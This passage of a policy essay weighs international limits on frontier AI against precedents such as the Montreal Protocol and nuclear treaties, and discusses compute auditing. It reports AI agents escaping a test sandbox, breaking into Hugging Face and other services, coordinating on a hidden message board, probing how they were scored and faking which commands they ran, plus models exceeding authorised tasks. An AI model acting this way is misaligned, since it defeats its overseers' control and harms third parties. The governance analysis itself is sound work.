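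Customers are less likely to pay for protection against disasters that mainly hurt other people. The law can make a company liable for those people's losses, but no company can pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion, and a $1 billion precaution would reduce the chance by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society but only $0.5 billion to the company, so the company won't take it.

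Governments could require companies to insure against the whole loss from an accident, but insurers would have to be willing to cover it. Boilers exploded often enough for the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler to estimate the risk. Nobody has such data on AI catastrophes, and a single one could bankrupt an insurer. American nuclear power had the same problem, and because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. In 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from ordinary business policies.

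Companies also compete for researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He calls the effect a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract talent and customers and others copy them.

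Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence. He thinks this would be a bad trade, because even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also suspects that some applicants praise the company's practices because they want a job there.

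### What companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It weakened the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the race argument applied to a single company, and it suggests that a voluntary pledge is weakest when competitors are close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

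OpenAI's behaviour was more encouraging. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got past controls on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

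A leading company can therefore stop some of its work even when its rivals have not agreed to do the same. But OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, and it could decide for itself when to resume. Commercial pressure may also have favoured shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product. That pressure would be weaker if customers did not notice the danger.

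Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the July attack could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
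- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to match it, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, Fudenberg and Koh report. Altman's promise is good evidence for the Race to the Top, although evaluators only watch what a company does, and a company gives up much less by agreeing to that than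 by agreeing to slow down.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord gives these companies a common standard, which could help if each is willing to be careful as long as the others are too. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would risk little more than bad publicity.

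Amodei does not think voluntary competition is enough. In June he called for compulsory tests and a government agency with power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November he proposed a law that would also set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, but he rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

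### Who gains when companies slow down together

Slowing down together could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself.

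Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the objection about small companies. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up could stay below these thresholds for years, but it would have to cross them to challenge the leaders.

The form of the slowdown also matters. If every company had to develop at the same reduced speed, the leader would stay ahead indefinitely. Fudenberg and Koh study a form of pacing that helps the challenger, which races until it catches up while the leader holds back. But their model has only two firms, so it can't show whether pacing would keep newcomers out.

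A safety rule can work even when a company supports it for profit. DuPont expected to gain from the restrictions on CFCs, and those restrictions still protected the ozone layer. But governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, and its assessment panels reported to all the parties. AI companies that set their own limits on the pace of development and hire their own auditors would have much more room to choose rules that suited them.

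### Races against imagined rivals

Competition is hard to justify if the rival is not really racing. American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By 1942 German officials had decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and kept their programme small. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were.

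The American project continued at full speed even after the Americans learned the truth about their rival. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory within weeks because he thought the reason for building a bomb had gone, but his colleagues stayed. The project had acquired other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan and had already built enormous factories to make material for the bomb, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

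In the late 1950s the US Air Force feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist, and the American response made the world more dangerous. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think that this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

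Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A country that always assumed its rivals were slower than they seemed would sometimes be badly surprised. Competition makes both overestimates and underestimates more likely, because each side has reason to hide its weaknesses, exaggerate its strengths or keep its best work secret.

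### The three risks of an AI race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that Americans are making the same mistake about China that they made about the missile gap. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race partly for their own benefit. They note that even American policy has been inconsistent, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its powerful H200 chips. But if Americans act as though there is a race, China may decide it has to compete.

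In their view, a race would carry three risks: the United States might lose, a shift in power might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of AI. They consider the third the most serious because a race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together.

The risk of war depends partly on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. If a government feared that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might be quick to attack in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing this. If he is right, war is less likely, but coming second in the race to superintelligence is also less disastrous, which weakens the case for racing.

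The evidence about China's intentions is less certain, because a secret programme would leave few public signs. The three researchers write only that China does not "yet" appear determined to race. Chinese companies are also close enough behind that the government could change course quickly.

One proposal is for the United States to do more safety research and share the results, even if China agrees to nothing. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have been dangerous to Americans too. AI safety methods are harder to share. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army, so a government might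 hesitate to share its best methods.

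## Do the lessons from chemicals and weapons apply to frontier AI?

An analogy, such as the one between nuclear locks and AI safety methods, is good evidence only if whatever explained success or failure in the first case is also present in the second. Other differences don't matter. The fact that CFCs are gases and AI models are software matters only if it affects something that made the Montreal Protocol work, such as scientists' ability to detect cheating. Similarities can also mislead. Nuclear weapons and AI both came from scientific breakthroughs, but that isn't why any arms treaty succeeded.

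The features in this table helped to decide how earlier treaties fared:

| | Ozone chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | About 15 companies | Nine states | Few states, but thousands of plants with suitable equipment | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Cost of giving it up | Low | High for states that rely on deterrence | Low for most armies | Possibly very high, in income and military power |
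| Substitutes | HCFCs, HFCs, water-based cleaners | Conventional forces or an ally's protection | Other weapons | Narrow AI for some tasks |
| Who suffers the harm | Everyone, including the producers' own citizens | The target, and the attacker if the target retaliates | Mainly the people attacked, though a disease could spread | The targets of misuse, or everyone if developers lose control |
| Agreement among scientists | Strong on the chemistry, weaker on the amount of damage | Strong | Strong | Weak on the chance of losing control |
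| Visibility of violations | High, after a delay | High for missiles, low for small stocks of material | High for large stockpiles, low for small amounts and most biological work | High for big data centres, low for what they compute |
| Dual use | No, since ordinary use did the damage | Partly | Almost entirely | Almost entirely |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |

AI carries more than one kind of risk, which complicates the row on who suffers the harm. Even rival countries have a common interest in preventing developers from losing control of a system, because the damage could reach the developer's own country, as ozone loss did. But an army that uses AI to defeat an enemy gains from the harm. An agreement on safeguards against losing control may therefore have better prospects than one on military uses, even if both cover the same model.

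A treaty is easier when there are few producers. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when the ozone hole first caused concern, and roughly as many companies are near the AI frontier. But anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them almost for free, which a buyer of CFCs could not do. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, whose agents can be grown, so a limit would have to take effect before a dangerous model leaves the company that made it.

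AI would also cost much more to give up. The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars, which is more than $60 billion today. Alibaba alone has planned to invest over $53 billion in AI. This suggests that companies hope to earn much more from AI than they did from CFCs, although it doesn't measure what a treaty would cost, because Alibaba could put the money to other uses. Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that a limit could cover only systems more capable than today's, so nobody would have to give up AI as a whole. The Montreal Protocol also began with a freeze.

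### Could safer AI replace the dangerous kind?

Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and had no use for chlorine, so chlorine-free HFCs could do the same job. The equivalent for AI would be a system that meets a customer's needs without the dangers of a highly capable autonomous one. Such systems already exist for some tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't break into a computer network. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a broader substitute called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things but take no actions of its own.

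*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for a much stricter plan, in which one international body would develop the most advanced AI and everyone else would have to stay below a threshold. The proposal would leave most AI development alone, on the grounds that models below the threshold take only supervised actions and people can largely control them. That description was reasonable in 2023, but companies now sell agents that work for long periods without supervision. A threshold based on the same reasoning would have to prohibit products that customers already use.

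Chemists could remove the chlorine from a refrigerant and still have a refrigerant. A general-purpose agent's usefulness is harder to separate from its danger, because both depend on its ability to plan, write software and get around obstacles. A system that only gives advice is also easy to turn into an agent, since a short program can repeatedly prompt it for the next step and carry out each answer.

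However, CFCs once looked irreplaceable too. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) notes that DuPont argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable substitutes shortly after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A limit on dangerous AI could similarly give companies a reason to invest in safer designs. But chemists had identified several promising substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s, and DuPont's real difficulty was cost. Researchers have proposed safer kinds of general AI, but nobody has shown that one can do the work of today's agents.

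A substitute can also bring its own dangers, as HFCs did by warming the climate. In a 2022 paper, researchers at an American drug company reported that they had taken a model that normally steered them away from toxic molecules and changed it to look for such molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The model was very narrow, so a treaty that exempted all narrow systems might soon need an amendment to cover the dangerous ones, just as the Montreal Protocol needed the Kigali Amendment to cover HFCs.

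### What scientists agreed on

Scientific consensus was incomplete when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear consensus among the conditions that let the treaty succeed. Atmospheric scientists agreed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, but their estimates of the damage had varied widely. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16 per cent in 1979 and at 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Scientists also disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic hole, which some attributed to changes in the winds.

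Governments restricted CFCs before the science was certain, contrary to the conventional story that Pielke sets out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, in which certain science led to public demand, then to political action and finally to substitutes. The United States banned most CFC sprays when the evidence was still mostly theoretical, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists could explain the ozone hole. People who want limits on AI can fairly argue that they don't need to wait for certainty either.

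The nearest equivalent to the ozone assessments is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments have therefore organised a joint scientific review without a treaty. But experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

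In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The survey is now old, and it asked experts to predict the effects of systems that did not exist.

Ozone scientists had a better way to settle their disagreements than AI researchers do. In August and September 1987, NASA flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction that destroys it, rose. No comparable measurement could settle the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the most convincing proof might be the catastrophe itself. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether models evade monitoring or whether particular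 safeguards stop them. Those tests may be enough to justify a cautious first limit, just as knowledge of the chemistry was enough to justify a freeze on CFCs. But by 1987 few atmospheric chemists thought that unlimited growth in CFCs was safe, whereas some prominent AI researchers still dismiss the danger of losing control of AI.

### The ozone hole and the attack on Hugging Face

Some people hoped that a recent AI incident would have the same effect as the ozone hole. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on four other services.

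Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked independently communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made it look as though they had run commands other than the ones they had actually run, though METR described this as small-scale.

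The assessment mainly covered one week in July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and METR did not establish when OpenAI found out. The attack therefore shows that current agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's instructions, but it does not show that they could permanently escape human control.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might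 not have covered the incident its sponsors cited.

Dozens of campaign groups and academics then asked Congress to investigate the attack, which they called "a historic inflection point" (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). In September two House members announced a bill to create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*), and senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

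None of this produced a law before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the chance to act before the elections "essentially shut". The race with China remained an argument against acting even after the attack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that senators at a hearing on 30 September disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

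The elections may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also counts more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many of those voters were worried about electricity and water, so we can't tell from the results how much the Hugging Face attack influenced them. At the start of December, Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI oversight, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to it.

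Governments adopted the Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. The same interval after OpenAI's disclosure would end in November 2028. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no formal part in the talks because nobody could yet explain it. The hole probably did more to bring about the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992. It is therefore too early to conclude that the Hugging Face attack has failed to prompt governments to act, though if Amodei is right to fear a far worse attack within 6 to 12 months, they have less time than the ozone negotiators had.

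The two shocks also affected the public differently. The ozone hole came back every spring, had a memorable name, and could be connected with skin cancer. The AI agents mostly harmed the computer systems of a company that many voters had never heard of. Similar incidents could still keep public attention on the issue, and Anthropic reported within weeks that its own models had broken out of test environments three times.

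### What researchers have drawn from nuclear history

Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology more often than with anything else covered here. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She grouped them by subject into the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic, because nuclear power regulators already require operators to show that they have kept risks below set limits.

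Researchers disagree about the value of secrecy. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to persuade colleagues not to publish research on nuclear fission before the war, and found that they had limited success at best. Toby Ord is more sceptical, because Soviet spies obtained key ideas even from Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them extra time at the end. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that secrecy can worsen a government's own decisions and destroy the trust that cooperation requires.

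They also disagree about whether inspectors could verify compliance with an AI treaty. Many of the works stress that software is easy to hide and changes quickly. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, and thinks the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled if governments concentrate on chips and prepare early. An "IAEA for AI" is a common proposal, but most of the analyses in the review warn against copying the agency directly. Their reasons include the agency's trouble with enforcement and the lack of any agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

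Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, whereas the NPT became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, China would see a treaty that froze today's American lead in AI as another Baruch Plan. A less one-sided balance might make agreement easier, which is an argument against the United States extending its lead first and negotiating later.

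Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and discuss radical proposals more easily. She is right about all three, but only the failed policies are evidence about what would happen with AI. The Baruch Plan, which failed, makes international ownership of AI easier to imagine but no more likely to succeed.

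Her selection of works also limits what we can conclude from their number. She left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI, so people who think the comparison is useless were unlikely to be included. Several of the writers acknowledge the deeper problem that nuclear history happened only once. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reduces this problem by comparing several international security agreements, since a lesson that holds for more than one of them is less likely to be an accident of the Cold War.

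### Functions or institutions?

In October 2023 Microsoft held a workshop with experts on aviation, nuclear, climate, physics and financial institutions. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the collection that followed, concludes that identifying which of these institutions' functions AI needs matters more than finding the institution that is the closest parallel. The four functions it identifies are managing the most serious risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and giving more countries access to AI's benefits.

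This approach avoids much fruitless argument, because inspectors can borrow the idea of comparing declared quantities with measured ones whether or not AI resembles uranium. The Montreal Protocol performed most of the functions on Microsoft's list, with panels to build agreement and a fund to help poorer countries. But the list has no clear counterpart to the protocol's binding limits or its trade restrictions on countries that hadn't joined. Microsoft sells AI, so it has a commercial reason to prefer standards to limits.

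Defenders of whole institutions can also reply that individual functions work poorly on their own. IAEA inspectors caught North Korea cheating, but other states had to decide what to do about it. Ozone experts influenced the limits partly because the treaty required governments to review those limits regularly. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report do similar work, but no government has to act on their findings.

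Some treaty functions would need to work much faster for AI. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect at least a year after they are proposed. Chinese developers are now six to seven months behind American ones, and if that gap holds, they would pass today's American frontier about halfway through that year. An AI treaty could let a technical body change the thresholds within limits that governments had agreed in advance, though states may hesitate to give outsiders that power over such a valuable technology.

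The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) borrows a policy tool, tradable permits, rather than an institution. Developers would need permits for computing power, and those that neglected safety would face higher costs. Random audits and rising penalties would make complying cheaper than cheating. If audits caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to be more than ten times what the company had gained. This might work inside one country, but between countries nobody could make a powerful state pay the fine.

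### Is climate change the closer comparison?

The carbon market comes from climate policy, which some writers find a more convincing analogy for AI than ozone or weapons. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its risks are also global and possibly irreversible but could arrive within years. The costs of restraint are similar too. Fossil fuels supply about 80 per cent of the world's energy, as illuminem notes in a comparison with ozone chemicals, and AI is becoming similarly widespread in the economy. Governments could remove CFCs from refrigerators without changing how most people worked, but they could not restrict all AI with so little disruption.

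Climate policy is mostly a warning about treaties that lack enforcement. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, and countries that leave face no trade ban. The American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* predicts similar trouble for AI, because states fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere and private companies now hold much of the power.

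*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI is even harder to govern. Most shared problems become easier to solve as the damage grows more visible, but a race to AGI could end before then, leaving states in a permanent prisoner's dilemma. This argument is strong if one developer can win suddenly and safely. It is weaker if the winner might lose control of its AI, because even a developer with no rivals would then have something to fear. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face may also make the danger visible before the race ends.

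Every country burns fossil fuels, but only a few companies train frontier models, and they depend on a small number of chip suppliers. This makes frontier AI easier to govern than the climate in one important way. Limiting the most advanced systems is more like limiting ozone-depleting chemicals in that there are few producers, but more like limiting carbon emissions in that restraint is costly and there is no ready substitute. Everyday AI, which thousands of companies build and use, is closer to climate on all three points.

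The climate record also offers a more hopeful lesson, which is that forecasts about a rival's intentions can be wrong. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that many campaigners saw China as an obstacle because it refused binding targets for years. China now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. But China could make money by selling solar panels, and nobody has yet found a way to make restraint in AI profitable.

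## Could a limit on frontier AI development be checked and enforced?

If restraint in AI is not in each party's own interest, an agreement has to provide ways to detect and penalize cheating. Negotiators would first need something measurable to limit. They might prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so detailed proposals tend to limit training compute instead. Compute is a rough guide to danger, as tonnage was to a battleship's power, but officials can measure it, and large amounts require scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

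### Counting training compute

Developers commonly estimate the compute needed to train a language model as follows:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula leaves out later training by trial and error, which developers have to add separately.

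Inspectors can also start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that they achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed in practice, 1,000 of these chips perform about 3.96 × 10^17 operations a second. They take about 29 days to reach 10^24 operations.

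With both estimates, inspectors could audit a data centre much as the IAEA audits a plutonium plant. If an operator declares only the 40-billion-parameter model but has run its 1,000 chips at that rate for 60 days, the chips have performed about 2.05 × 10^24 operations. Of these, 1.09 × 10^24 are unaccounted for, enough to train a second model of the same size. Missing plutonium is always alarming, but the missing operations might have a harmless explanation, because the chips could have been answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips had been doing as well as how many there were.

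The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Reaching that total in 29 days would take 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, they would draw 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. The 1,000-chip cluster would draw only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. A limit near today's frontier would therefore be much easier to police than a strict one.

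### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have written out a strict limit in full. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely. They think this could take decades. Their draft treaty has these thresholds:

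| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling on training compute at about a hundredth of what the largest runs now use. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025, and people could keep using those models. The ceiling is low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better training methods will make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

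Governments would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Under favourable conditions, 16 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

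Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. The 1,000-chip cluster in the example could reach the ceiling within a month, so the draft depends on detecting clusters of a size that they are unsure agencies could find. The detection methods include satellites, sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers, whom other countries would promise to shelter.

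At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together exchange much more data than chips answering questions, so slower connections between chips could prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

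The draft would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, but not specialised work such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They could conceivably do this for the leading companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate employ about 5,000 technical staff, but some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech, and AI research has far more commercial uses than bomb design.

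Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would have to agree unanimously to any challenge inspection, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single country can block a challenge inspection. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and see everything the inspectors find.

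A country that found a serious violation could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. All parties would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. Agreeing on the grounds for an attack might prevent some misunderstandings, but a nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to keep that promise while another country is bombing its territory.

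### An "IAEA for AI" and a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder system that would let frontier development continue. Governments would first require their own companies to report large training runs, assess the risks and let outsiders test the models. An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also help more countries benefit from the technology.

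The agency could begin with remote checks, such as sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Reply times can also help show whether a chip is in the country its owner claims. Inspections of data centres would come later. Belfield expects the whole system to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

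A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would sell advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, as the NPT makes exports of nuclear material depend on IAEA safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards.

| | MIRI draft | Belfield's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Make frontier development safer |
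| Main threshold | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Extra scrutiny from about 10^26 FLOP, rising over time |
| Leadership | The United States and China | Probably the United States and its allies |
| Restrictions on research | Yes | No |
| Pressure on outsiders | No chips, and sabotage or force as a last resort | No advanced chips |

Belfield's plan requires less of governments and builds on existing controls. But he thinks his agency would more likely be a group of American allies without China, partly because of mistrust over spying. Such an agency could stop an ally from becoming a haven for reckless developers, but it could not assure either the United States or its main rival, China, that the other was holding back. The MIRI draft puts both countries in charge because no limit would last long without them.

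### Could access to chips do the work of Article 4?

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol pressed countries to join the ozone treaty by restricting trade with those that stayed outside. Chip suppliers could exert similar pressure, since very few companies can make what a frontier developer needs. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips require. Belfield contrasts this with the goods under nuclear export controls, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

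This concentration could make chips a stronger incentive than Article 4 was. In the earlier ten-country example, joining a treaty cost each country 4 and gave all ten a benefit of 1, and the trade ban worked only after most countries had joined. Suppose instead that a few chip suppliers impose a loss of L on every outsider from the start. If z other countries have joined:

joining = (z + 1) − 4 = z − 3

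staying out = z − L

A country does better by joining whenever L is more than 3, even if nobody else has joined. There is no tipping point, so the treaty does not depend on each country trusting the others to join. Countries with no AI industry might lose much less than 3, but they are the least able to build a frontier model.

The threat of losing access to chips is weak against the two countries that matter most. The United States is itself a leading supplier, and its allies are unlikely to cut it off. China has limited access to advanced chips and is building its own industry, which already produces some notable AI chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Offering to restore China's access if it accepts limits would give it an incentive that today's export controls lack. But the offer becomes less valuable as Chinese chips improve, and Chinese leaders might doubt that a future American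 government would honour it. Access to chips could therefore bring other countries into an agreement between the United States and China, but probably couldn't produce that agreement.

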